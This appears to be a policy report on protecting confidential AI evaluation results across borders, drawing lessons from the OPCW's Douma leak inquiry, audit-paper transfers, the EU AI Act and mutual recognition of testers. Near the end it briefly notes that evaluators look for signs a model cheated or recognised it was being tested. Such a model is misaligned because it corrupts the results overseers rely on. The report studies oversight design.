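The OPCW's own procedure had a hard test in 2019. In May an internal engineering assessment appeared on a website, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The assessment covered two cylinders from Douma, the site of an alleged chemical attack in Syria, and conflicted with the OPCW's published conclusions. In July the Director-General ordered an inquiry, led by his deputy, Odette Melono. Two outside investigators assisted her, according to her *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* (2020).

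In February 2020 the inquiry found that two former officials, whom it called Inspectors A and B, had disclosed highly protected information to people who had no need to know it (Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*). *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds* reported that the OPCW called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated". The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, but the two men refused to take part. Inspector B had left the OPCW before the team did most of its work and had kept approaching former colleagues about it. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported that both men might face legal action, but no criminal trial of either is publicly known.

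The OPCW identified the leakers within seven months but, as far as the public knows, could not or did not bring them before a criminal court. A senior OPCW officer also ran an inquiry into people who had challenged the organisation's work. The outside investigators reduced this conflict of interest, but critics of the Douma report still had an obvious reason to distrust the result.

### Audit papers sent abroad

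Auditors' working papers contain clients' commercial secrets. When a European company sells shares in the United States, the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), may want to inspect its European auditor's papers. EU law allows the papers to be transferred only if the European Commission has found that the foreign regulator meets adequate requirements, including on secrecy. The regulators on both sides must also have a reciprocal working arrangement that protects trade secrets.

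The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/1297* (2022) approved the PCAOB and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, finding that both have adequate safeguards "prohibiting and sanctioning disclosure" by current and former staff. The approval ends on 31 July 2028 because the two sides don't yet fully rely on each other's oversight. The European Commission can repeal it earlier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1992* (2025) approved Britain's Financial Reporting Council without an end date, but each member state still has to agree working arrangements with the Council before papers can be transferred.

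Britain runs the same kind of check in the other direction. After Brexit, it kept the EU's existing approvals of foreign regulators, as *Approval of Third Country Competent Authorities* provides. The EU had approved China's audit authorities in 2019, so a state doesn't have to be a close ally to be approved.

None of these approvals obliges the other state to prosecute a leak. Europe's remedy is to stop sending papers. There is decent evidence that the system gets regulators to cooperate. They have inspected auditors jointly, and the PCAOB has relied on some European inspections. There is less evidence about whether leaks are punished. Between 2015 and 2017 PCAOB staff gave the accounting firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits they planned to inspect, and American prosecutors won convictions for fraud. But the lists were American secrets, so the case doesn't show whether the United States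 would punish a leak of European ones. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans aren't property, which made such fraud charges much harder to sustain.

| | Euratom | Classified information agreements | Chemical weapons inspections | Audit oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the secret | Officials and anyone else with access | The receiving government, its staff and contractors | OPCW staff, and states that receive its information | The approved regulator and its staff |
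| Who investigates a leak | The home state | The receiving government, which reports to the sender | The OPCW's Director-General | The foreign regulator or its state |
| Who punishes | The home state, which must prosecute on request | The home state, if it chooses | The OPCW; a national court after a waiver | The foreign regulator or its state |
| If the home state does nothing | The Court of Justice can rule against it | The sender can stop sharing | Non-binding recommendations; possible American sanctions | The EU can withdraw approval |
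| Evidence that it works | No well-known prosecution | Japan's conviction over Aegis data, under an older law | The Douma inquiry identified two leakers; no known trial | Joint inspections; no test with leaked European papers |

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" and must secure it against cyberattacks, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*.

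Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" with which they have an arrangement guaranteeing "an adequate level of confidentiality", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. This resembles the audit rules, but paragraph 5 sets out no procedure for deciding what is adequate, includes no expiry date, and does not require the other state to punish a leak.

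Paragraph 5 refers to "regulatory authorities", and neither the UK institute nor the US one has regulatory powers, so the AI Office might be unable to use it to send them a confidential evaluation of, for example, a new Mistral model. An agreement that a British regulator or government department also signed would be safer. Article 78 may not apply at all to a voluntary joint test, because such a test doesn't necessarily involve applying the AI Act.

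No arrangement under paragraph 5 appears to be public. The agreement between Britain and the EU on classified information might meet that paragraph's test, but only for classified material. The AI Office and Singapore signed a cooperation arrangement in November 2024 that includes joint testing, though neither side seems to have presented it as a confidentiality arrangement under paragraph 5.

### Clauses for an AI testing agreement

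Copying Article 194 into an agreement between Britain and the United States would do little about the London leak. Britain would promise to treat the American developer's scores like its own institute's, which British criminal law probably doesn't protect either. Each state would have to create a minimum offence, as Britain did for Euratom. In Britain this would require an Act of Parliament, because ministers can't create a crime by signing a treaty.

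The agreement should also cover models that come directly from companies in the other state. In the London leak case, the developer dealt directly with the UK institute, so an agreement that protected only information from the US government would not cover the scores.

| Clause | Source of the idea | Effect in the London leak |
|---|---|---|
| Protect marked test results, methods and documents, whoever produced them | Wider than existing classified information agreements | Covers scores the UK institute measured |
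| Bind staff, contractors, seconded officials and former staff | Euratom | Covers the employee, even if she has resigned |
| Make a deliberate leak a crime, wherever it happens, with at least two years as the maximum sentence | Euratom, plus a minimum offence | Lets Britain charge her without proving a link to a foreign power |
| End secrecy for scores soon after release, but protect dangerous methods for longer | The institutes' own practice in 2024 | She leaked before release, so the duty still applied |
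| Require the developer's consent before the institute shares results onward | Originator consent | Stops the institute from forwarding the scores, but not her |
| Report a suspected leak immediately and use an outside investigator | Classified information agreements; the Douma inquiry | The developer and the US government learn what happened |
| Send the case to prosecutors on request, with written reasons if they decline | Euratom, softened | The US can ask for a prosecution in London |
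| Waive a seconded official's immunity for leaks | Chemical weapons inspections | Matters only if she worked in the other state |
| Pay the developer a capped sum for leaks by institute staff | American chemical weapons law | The developer doesn't have to sue her |
| Check each state's rules in advance and review them every few years | Audit oversight | The US can suspend sharing if Britain ignores the leak |

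If this agreement had been in force, the institute would have had to report the leak as soon as the newspaper published the scores. An outside investigator would have checked the access logs and interviewed the team. Once the evidence pointed to the employee, the US government could have asked Britain to refer the case to British prosecutors, who would have applied British law to acts that took place in Britain. The mirror-image test would have been irrelevant because nobody would have needed to extradite her. The developer would have received its capped payment whether or not a jury convicted her.

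The agreement would cover an institute's contractors, but no government employer could enforce it against a firm that works only for a developer. Each state could require firms based there to register and accept the same duties before they test an unreleased model from the other state. Congress would also have to go beyond the Trade Secrets Act, which does not cover most contractors. Otherwise, British secrets would have less protection in the United States than American secrets would have in Britain.

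### Would a state prosecute its own official?

Britain has punished some officials who leaked material about the United States but not others. David Keogh went to prison for leaking the record of Bush's talks with Blair. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on members of the UN Security Council before the Iraq war. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004, as her lawyers were seeking the government's legal advice on the war.

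A trial can embarrass the home state more than the leak did, and the state may also have wider reasons to avoid one. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office stopped investigating arms deals between BAE Systems and Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to end security cooperation. Britain belonged to an anti-bribery treaty that bars states from letting relations with another country influence such cases, but the House of Lords still upheld the decision.

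The London leak is an easier case, because the British government wants American models and the employee has endangered its access to them. Prosecuting her would show Washington and the developer that Britain takes their secrets seriously. Reluctance to prosecute is a much bigger problem when the government gains from the leak, for example if a minister quietly encouraged an official to pass an American model's design to a British company. A duty to prosecute would not work well there, because the people responsible for honouring it would have something to hide. The developer's state would have to rely on compensation and suspension instead.

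This is why the clause on prosecution should ask for a referral and written reasons rather than adopt Euratom's stronger-sounding "shall prosecute". British prosecutors have to decide independently whether the evidence is good enough, so a minister can't honestly promise another government a trial. Written reasons at least make inaction visible. The two states could also publish the number of suspected leaks each year and the outcome of each case, much as the OPCW's Director-General reports annually on breaches.

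### Leaks in the public interest

Gun's supporters regard her as a whistleblower, and Russian and Syrian supporters of the two Douma inspectors said the same about them. Any agreement that punishes evaluators will eventually apply to someone many people admire. This objection is especially serious for AI testing, which is meant to find out whether a product is dangerous. If a tester learned that a developer was about to release a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and her superiors ignored her, a criminal offence with no defence would put pressure on her to stay quiet.

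However, a single tester may be wrong about the danger, or may see only part of the evidence. She could also make things worse by publishing. If she reports that a model can break into a particular kind of network, attackers learn where to look, even if she leaves out the method.

Even if the treaty provides no defence, Britain must still respect freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights when it punishes an evaluator. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a press officer who had lost his job for giving a newspaper letters that suggested political interference with prosecutors. The court considered whether he had another effective way to raise the matter, the public interest in the information, whether it was genuine, the damage the leak did, his motives, and the severity of the punishment.

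Some of those factors favor the London employee. The scores were genuine, nobody paid her, and she withheld the prompts and methods that would have helped criminals. But if she went straight to a reporter without warning anyone who could have delayed the release, she would probably lose on the question the court considers first. The developer planned to release the model within weeks and might have published the same scores then.

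A workable clause would name officials outside the institute, in both countries, whom any tester may warn without asking permission. The officials would have to respond within, for example, 14 days. If they didn't, and the model posed a serious and imminent danger, the tester would have a legal defence for telling the public as much as was necessary to explain the danger. The defence should never cover disclosing model weights or a working method for getting past safeguards. In 2020 the Law Commission recommended a public interest defence for official secrets cases in England and Wales, along with an independent commissioner to receive concerns, but Parliament hasn't adopted either.

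A defence slightly weakens the deterrent, and a developer may object to it for that reason. But an offence without one might never lead to a conviction, because prosecutors would hesitate to charge a sympathetic tester and a jury might refuse to convict her. The offence should also apply only to people who received access for testing, so that the London reporter wouldn't commit it by publishing what the tester sent him.

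### Members with weak secrecy law

Partners can provide equivalent protection under different laws. ISIC Japan (2021) describes "substantive equivalence" as comparable levels of protection that all partners recognise, whatever laws and organisations each uses to achieve them. When Japan and the United States signed their agreement in 2007, Japan's secrecy law was weaker than the United States wanted. The two governments began regular consultations on information security in 2009, and in 2013 Japan passed a much broader secrecy law with prison sentences of up to ten years. A partner with weak law can therefore strengthen it after signing, though this took Japan six years and the new law was very unpopular.

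It isn't obvious which members of the Network are the weak ones. Under a treaty that ranked members by the harshness of their criminal law, Singapore would come above the AI Office, whose staff mainly face disciplinary action. The EU could match a British offence only through criminal laws in its member states.

An advance check like the one for audit regulators would let a developer's state examine another member's whole system, including clearances, access logs and whether anyone enforces the rules. It would learn more from visits than from statutes, since a state can have a strict secrecy law and rarely use it. A member that hadn't yet passed could still work on public models, or receive scores after release, while the others shared unreleased models with each other.

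Such a check would leave some members outside, possibly for years, with less influence over how the others test the strongest models. But admitting them early would hurt every member. If the UK institute could forward protected scores to a partner whose staff faced no real penalty for leaking them, an American developer would have to assume its scores were only as safe as they would be with the weakest member, and would probably send the UK institute less.

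## How mutual recognition of accreditation works

Accreditation is a formal finding by an authorised body that an evaluator is competent to carry out stated kinds of test. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each state accepts the other's accreditations, or the results of accredited bodies, as its own. Checking another country's whole system for protecting secrets takes visits, paperwork and often years. States make that effort in several industries because they can then rely on each other's testers instead of repeating their work. For example, after French inspectors visit a medicine factory near Lyon, American regulators can read the report instead of inspecting the factory themselves.

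### Results, competence and legal status

A state can agree to accept as little as a single result. If the UK institute measures a model's score on hacking tasks, the US institute can use that score instead of running the test itself, without having to judge the UK institute's other work.

A state that recognises a foreign laboratory's competence commits itself to accepting the laboratory's future results. Suppose a British accreditor finds that a laboratory in London properly tests AI models' hacking abilities. An American agency that accepts this finding will also accept the laboratory's future scores, as long as they come from the kinds of test the accreditor checked.

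The UK Parliament could create a statutory status for evaluators that gave them the right to test unreleased models and made them liable to prison for leaks. If Congress recognised that status, an evaluator from London could demand access to a Californian company's unreleased models, and Congress would have to decide which American penalties she would face for a leak.

Agreement on one of these doesn't bring agreement on the others. Accepting the London score would give the UK institute no right to test the next model, and accepting the laboratory's competence wouldn't make a leak by its staff a crime in either country. The United States and the European Community signed one mutual recognition agreement in 1998, with separate annexes for different products. The telecommunications annex lets American bodies certify equipment against European rules, which gives them a status in European law.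 The medicines annex only concerned reliance on factory inspections, yet the two sides never fully implemented it, according to *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) from the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act could give assessment bodies outside the EU a status similar to the one under the telecommunications annex.

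### How a laboratory becomes accredited

The usual standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017. A laboratory applies to an accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain, with a list of the tests it wants covered. Assessors read its procedures, visit its premises and watch staff at work. They check that staff are competent, that the methods measure what the laboratory claims, that the laboratory knows how uncertain its results are, and that someone could repeat the test from its records. Where possible, the laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories, as three institutes did informally in the Network's 2024 pilot.

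If the assessors are satisfied, the accreditor publishes a list of the tests it has approved, known as the scope. Accreditation to measure lead in water doesn't cover measuring lead in paint. Accreditation also doesn't mean that the things a laboratory tests are safe.

The standard's confidentiality clause makes the laboratory responsible, through "legally enforceable commitments", for all information it obtains or creates during its work. In the London leak case, the scores that the UK institute measured itself would count as information it created, so they would be confidential unless the customer published them or agreed to their publication. Staff and contractors must keep the information secret except where the law requires disclosure.

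However, the clause mainly protects the laboratory's customer. A developer that pays for a test is a customer, but a government institute that tests a model for its own purposes may have no customer, in which case the developer would need a contract for the same protection. The clause also sets no penalty for the person who leaks. If the UK institute were accredited, its accreditor could respond to the London leak by demanding better controls or suspending the accreditation, but it couldn't fine the employee.

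### Who checks the accreditors

ISO/IEC 17011 is the standard for accreditors. It bars an accreditor from selling the kind of testing it assesses or advising laboratories on how to pass. The people who decide whether to accredit a laboratory can't be the ones who assessed it. The accreditor must assess part of the laboratory's work at least every two years and renew the whole accreditation at least every five. It must also keep what its assessors see confidential.

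Accreditors then review one another. A team from several countries' accreditors examines the files of the one under review, interviews its staff and watches it assess laboratories. Regional groups organise most of these reviews and must pass a review themselves. *International Recognition*, from IAAC, the regional group for the Americas, explains that a group without this approval can't take part in the international system or offer its members the benefits.

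ILAC used to handle international recognition of accreditation for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF handled it for bodies that certify products, people and management systems. The two merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which began operating on 1 January 2026, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation* by the American accreditor ANAB. Global ACI runs a single agreement, the Global ACI Multilateral Recognition Arrangement (MRA), which replaces the ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement mentioned in older documents (Global ACI, 2026). UKAS notes that accreditations from before the merger remain valid, so laboratories don't have to apply again.

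Accreditors can promise to treat each other's accreditations as equal to their own, but only a legislature can make a government accept a foreign test. UKAS's description of the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" is therefore too optimistic. In 2008 the EU passed a regulation that requires national authorities to accept the accreditations of any European accreditor that has passed its review, along with the results of the laboratories it has accredited.

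### The Common Criteria for IT security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for judging whether IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards, have the security features their manufacturers claim. Governments recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.

A manufacturer hires a laboratory to test the product and examine its design. The laboratory normally needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 and a licence from the national certifier, which is usually a government agency, such as BSI in Germany. The certifier supervises the evaluation and issues the certificate. In the United States, NIST, the parent agency of the US institute, already runs a programme that accredits these laboratories.

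The other members recognise the certificate but not the laboratory's licence. A laboratory with only a German licence can't evaluate products for the American certifier, even though the United States accepts German certificates for products the same laboratory has tested.

Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those from other members. Before a country can issue certificates that the others recognise, experts from other members shadow its certifier through evaluations of real products. Members recheck each certifier about every five years.

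The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and the evaluation becomes more thorough at each level. At EAL2 the laboratory tests the product and reads a basic description of its design. At EAL4 it also examines source code or hardware designs. At EAL7 the manufacturer must describe parts of the design in formal mathematics.

The arrangement used to cover certificates up to EAL4, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* by the consultancy Corsec. The version that governments ratified in September 2014 lowered the general limit to EAL2, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. It made an exception for certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements and tests for one type of product, written jointly by experts from several countries. Such a profile can include checks up to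 EAL4.

Supporters of the lower limit argued that evaluations at the higher levels depended too much on the evaluator. One laboratory might spend weeks trying to break into a product while another worked through a checklist, and both products could receive the same certificate. Under the new rules, members recognized evaluations above EAL2 only for products where they had agreed in advance what the laboratory had to do.

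European agencies kept most high-assurance work within a smaller group. Under their agreement, SOG-IS (2010), members recognise higher-level certificates in specialised fields called technical domains, such as smart cards, if the certifier has qualified to issue them. For one group of certificates, BSI dates the start of recognition to April 2010 for British and Dutch certificates and May 2013 for Spanish ones. Since February 2025, a legally binding EU scheme has been replacing SOG-IS among EU members.

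The smaller group also made it easier to protect secrets. To evaluate a smart card chip to a high assurance level, a laboratory needs the manufacturer's confidential designs and knowledge of attack methods, such as recovering a secret key by measuring the chip's power consumption. Few laboratories have these skills, and the European group restricts who can read its catalogue of attack methods because criminals could use it.

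Governments also wanted to protect their own secrets, so the original arrangement, on the Common Criteria website, lets a member reject a certificate when it wants to use the product for protecting classified information. The member can still accept the certificate for other uses.

Even high-assurance evaluations can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers led by a Czech university announced that some Infineon chips with Common Criteria certificates generated weak cryptographic keys. In response, Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. When several countries rely on one evaluation, a flaw it misses can affect all of them.

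### Inspecting medicine factories

Under the *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* (1998), each side would rely on the other's inspections if it found the other's regulatory system equivalent. Equivalent meant similar enough for the inspection reports to be useful, not identical. The FDA and European regulators never got the annex fully working. They restarted the equivalence assessments in 2014, according to ECA Academy's *MRA*, and the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* replaced the annex in March 2017.

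The EU only had to assess the FDA. It audited the agency, compared the two sides' rules and approved the agency in June 2017. The FDA had a much larger job because every EU country has its own inspectors. It had to decide whether each country's authority was "capable", and an authority could meet that standard without following the FDA's procedures.

USTR's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices*, published by the US trade representative's office, lists seven criteria. They include legal power to inspect factories, proper handling of conflicts of interest, trained inspectors, sufficient resources and the means to act against dangerous medicines. Each country had to send the FDA:

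- a report on an audit of its authority that the FDA had been invited to observe;
- four of its own inspection reports;
- a questionnaire on conflicts of interest;
- its procedures for training inspectors and finalising reports, with the training files of the inspectors who wrote the four reports;
- a list of the factories it oversaw.

The FDA then had 70 days from receiving the English translation to reach a decision. With two teams, it could assess only two authorities at a time. The annex couldn't take effect until the FDA had approved eight authorities, and it would have expired on 15 July 2019 if the FDA hadn't finished assessing the rest.

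| Date | European authorities the FDA had approved for human medicines |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 |
| 1 June 2018 | 14 |
| 28 November 2018 | 20 |
| 26 June 2019 | 27 |
| 11 July 2019 | 28, including the UK |

The FDA approved Slovakia, the last remaining country, four days before the deadline. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the whole assessment took five years, but it ended 21 years after the original annex.

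The FDA's approval of a foreign authority can be partial. Malta's doesn't cover sterile medicines, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Slovakia's covers only factories that make a certain kind of chemical ingredient for oral medicines. The FDA could therefore approve a small authority for the inspections it did well without accepting its other inspections.

The agreement has also expanded slowly. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), it began to cover veterinary medicines in May 2023, with 16 EU countries approved at the start, and the FDA finished assessing the rest on 29 May 2026. Human vaccines are still not covered, although the annex called for a decision on them by July 2022.

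Under the annex, each side accepts reports by the other side's authorities on factories in their own countries, but this means relying only on the reports' "factual findings". If French inspectors find a contaminated filling line, the FDA doesn't have to send its own team to confirm it, but it still decides whether the contamination breaks American law. The FDA can ask the French authority for an existing report, which should arrive within 30 days, or for a new inspection.

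### The confidentiality commitment

Inspection reports can reveal how a company makes its products. The FDA used to remove trade secrets before sending its reports to Europe, according to Pink Sheet, a trade publication. Confidentiality arrangements had existed since 2003 but didn't allow a full exchange. European regulators who received a report without key details might reasonably have wanted to inspect the factory themselves.

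Congress made fuller sharing possible in 2012. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the FDA can agree in writing to share drug companies' trade secrets with a foreign government, but the FDA commissioner must first certify that the government has the legal authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The commissioner can't delegate this decision. The foreign government must promise to keep the information secret until the company consents to disclosure or the US government declares a relevant public health emergency. To receive inspection reports, the foreign government must also have the power to obtain the information itself, and it may use the information only for civil regulation.

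In August 2017 the FDA, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, announced such an agreement. The EMA's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) called it a milestone because the FDA could now send full inspection reports. In the text on the FDA website, the European bodies promise to use any appropriate exemption to refuse public requests for the information. They also promise to tell the FDA about changes in EU law that would weaken the information's protection, and normally to warn it if a court or parliament demands the information. The FDA made a similar commitment.

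Neither side intended the text to create legal rights or obligations. Its practical strength comes from existing laws, such as the EU treaty's duty of secrecy for European officials and the Trade Secrets Act for American ones. It resembles the 2024 memorandum between the UK and US institutes in that respect, except that the FDA first had to certify that its partner could keep secrets.

The agreement with the EU's central bodies didn't cover the national inspectors. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the FDA had to sign a similar commitment with each country before sending it unredacted reports. The EU bodies can't pass American trade secrets to a national regulator until that regulator has signed its commitment. Spain accepted a further restriction. According to the FDA, if Spain's regulator needs to tell Spanish regional authorities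 about the FDA's confidential information, it must describe the information only in general terms and show the FDA its message first.

American law also protects information that foreign governments send to the FDA. The FDA doesn't have to release information about a drug factory inspection, for example, in response to a freedom of information request if a foreign agency provided it voluntarily, under a written agreement, and on condition that it stay secret. This protection lasts for the period set in the agreement, or up to 36 months if the agreement doesn't set one. It doesn't allow the FDA to withhold information from Congress or defy a court order.

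The FDA uses the annex's seven criteria to judge whether an authority can inspect factories. None of them concerns keeping secrets. Under a separate law, the FDA judges whether the authority can protect trade secrets, so an authority could pass either assessment and fail the other.

### What made recognition possible

In both cases, recognition worked best when the members had agreed on what evaluators should do. Factory inspectors had detailed manufacturing rules to check against, and the Common Criteria members kept recognizing certificates above EAL2 where they had written the tests together. Recognition did not require identical institutions, since the FDA is one large agency while some of its European partners are small and cover only certain products.

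The members also watched each other work. The FDA could observe the audits, certifiers shadowed new members, and accreditors joined each other's assessments. An observer can see an inspector overlook an obvious problem, which would be hard to learn from reading the country's inspection law.

The 1998 annex failed despite good intentions. The 2017 version had a timetable and gave the European side a reason to get every country approved. Importers in the EU normally have to retest batches of medicine, and the 2017 annex exempted batches tested in the United States only once the FDA had recognised all the national authorities. A delay in recognising Slovakia's authority therefore cost German importers money too. Congress had also changed the law in 2012 to let the FDA share trade secrets. Otherwise, European regulators would still have received redacted reports.

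### What recognition saved

The FDA recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign authorities in the 2025 fiscal year, 368 in the EU and 24 in the UK, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. It still carried out 199 routine inspections of its own in the EU, but that count includes medical device factories, which the agreement doesn't cover, so it doesn't measure how often the FDA repeated European work.

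The FDA might not have visited all 392 factories that year, so it probably avoided fewer trips than that. The savings are still substantial for an agency that made 897 routine inspections abroad in the same year, a figure that again includes device factories. The Belgian regulator FAMHP expected the agreement to free up resources on both sides (*EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, 2019). The FDA says it can now concentrate more on riskier factories elsewhere.

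Since October 2025, European regulators have also been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States, for example in India. They decide case by case and may then postpone their own inspection.

Importers save money as well. Since July 2019 they have been able to skip the usual retesting of human medicines made and tested in the United States, if each batch comes with the manufacturer's certificate. Common Criteria recognition also lets a manufacturer pay for one evaluation instead of one in each country. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public estimate of either saving, or of what the five years of FDA assessments cost.

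### When confidence fails

All three systems repeat their checks and allow members to respond to a single bad result without ending the whole arrangement.

| | Laboratory accreditation | Common Criteria | Medicine factory inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repeats the check | The accreditor checks the laboratory; other accreditors check the accreditor | Other members' certifiers | Auditors from the authority's own side, with the FDA free to observe audits of European authorities |
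| How often | At least every five years for a laboratory; about every four for an accreditor | About every five years | Every five to six years for European authorities |
| Response to one doubtful result | A regulator can ask for another test | A member can reject the certificate for classified uses | A regulator can reject the report or inspect the factory itself |
| Response to wider failure | Suspend the laboratory or the accreditor | Stop recognising the certifier's new certificates | Suspend the authority |

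In the medicines agreement, a regulator that rejects a report has to give reasons and can ask its authors for an explanation. It can also inspect a factory in the other side's territory at any time, but it must give notice and let the local authority join. The drafters meant these inspections to be exceptional.

Either side can suspend an authority without the other's agreement, though it must give its reasons in writing and discuss them if asked. The authority's earlier reports remain acceptable unless there is a safety reason to reject them. The suspension continues until both sides agree to lift it or the authority passes a new assessment. If a European authority goes six years without an audit, the FDA can audit it directly.

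There is no well-known case of the FDA suspending a European authority under these rules, and the FDA lists all 27 EU countries as approved for human medicines. It is therefore unclear whether the FDA would suspend a large authority, such as Germany's, if it then had to send its own inspectors to hundreds of factories.

If a British medicines inspector leaked an American company's trade secrets to a newspaper, his inspection reports might still be accurate. In its commitment on the FDA website, the British regulator warns that public disclosure "could seriously jeopardize" further cooperation. The FDA could stop sending the regulator trade secrets but go on accepting its inspections. The FDA would have to leave any punishment of the inspector to Britain, as the American developer probably would after the London leak.

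## Whether mutual recognition could work for frontier model evaluators

The FDA could assess France's medicine inspectors because France already had an inspectorate with legal powers and written rules. No country appears to run an official accreditation scheme for evaluators of frontier models, so countries that signed an agreement now would have very little to recognise. Illinois and California have passed laws on AI auditors that foreign firms can probably use, but these laws give little weight to a firm's standing in its own country.

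### Foreign auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois' SB 315 is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audit duty starts in 2028 and covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The audit provisions contain no nationality or residence test, so a London firm could qualify.

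An auditor under the Illinois Act checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework and the Act's reporting rules, but doesn't have to test the model. The developer must provide whatever the audit reasonably requires, but it may forbid copying, require the auditor to work on its premises and impose confidentiality terms. The audit provisions set no penalty for an auditor who breaks those terms, so a developer whose auditor leaked information from London would have to rely mainly on its contract.

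A developer can also satisfy the Act by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. A foreign rule, such as a British or European one, can't qualify however strict it is, even though Illinois admits foreign auditors.

California's SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant can be a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation, and the law doesn't require it to be American. Apollo Research could probably apply, but the UK institute probably couldn't because the list doesn't include government bodies.

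One clause in SB 813 comes close to recognising foreign results. Where practicable, the agency must let organisations reuse audits and assessments that they prepared for "substantially similar requirements", and the clause doesn't limit these to American requirements. But designation doesn't give an evaluator the right to test anything, and developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. BSA, a software trade group, called the scheme premature, partly because California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited.

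Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from selling or conducting certain AI audits. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no nationality test. An earlier version of the bill would have forbidden auditors to disclose confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the summary of the enacted version doesn't mention that ban.

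Neither state could easily turn these laws into a mutual agreement. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress to consent to their binding agreements with foreign powers. California could accept British evaluators under its own rules, but it would probably need Congress's consent to make a binding commitment to Britain in return.

### Britain's roadmap and Article 39 of the AI Act

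The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance favoured developing the profession, through a code of ethics and a skills framework, before accrediting firms. That order makes sense, since an accreditor needs settled methods to check a firm against. But it means Britain gives frontier model evaluators no official status that it could ask other countries to recognise.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets a foreign testing body do the work of a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to check products. The foreign body's country must have an agreement with the EU, and the body must meet the EU's requirements or equivalent ones. But notified bodies check high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems. The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which gives notified bodies no role. A British firm with Article 39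 status might assess a facial recognition system built on an American model, but its status wouldn't cover an evaluation of the model itself.

EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the AI Office can also run evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice normally requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators too. Those evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. They don't have to be European or hold any accreditation, so a developer can already choose a foreign evaluator to help it comply with EU law.

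### Competence, independence and confidentiality

The most relevant international text on testing methods is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for third-party evaluators that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. It covers tests that software scores without a person judging each answer. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, run each question several times and check automated judges against human ones. It also recommends that they keep full logs, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and look for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test. An accreditor could turn much of this into a checklist.

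The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming of safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also leaves out how to build new tests and interpret results. These gaps include much of what the institutes do with unreleased models. For example, an accreditor couldn't use the guidance alone to judge whether the UK institute had properly tested Mythos in the simulated network attack.

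Two evaluators who follow the guidance may still get different scores. The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score, to stop evaluators from tailoring their prompts to the questions that count. On a set of 40 hacking challenges, such as the one the US institute used in 2024, that would leave 8 to 12 for the final score, so one extra success would raise it by roughly 8 to 12.5 percentage points. The guidance calls the split a rule of thumb, and an evaluator could use a larger test, but a recognition agreement would still have to set how far two scores may differ before anyone has to investigate.

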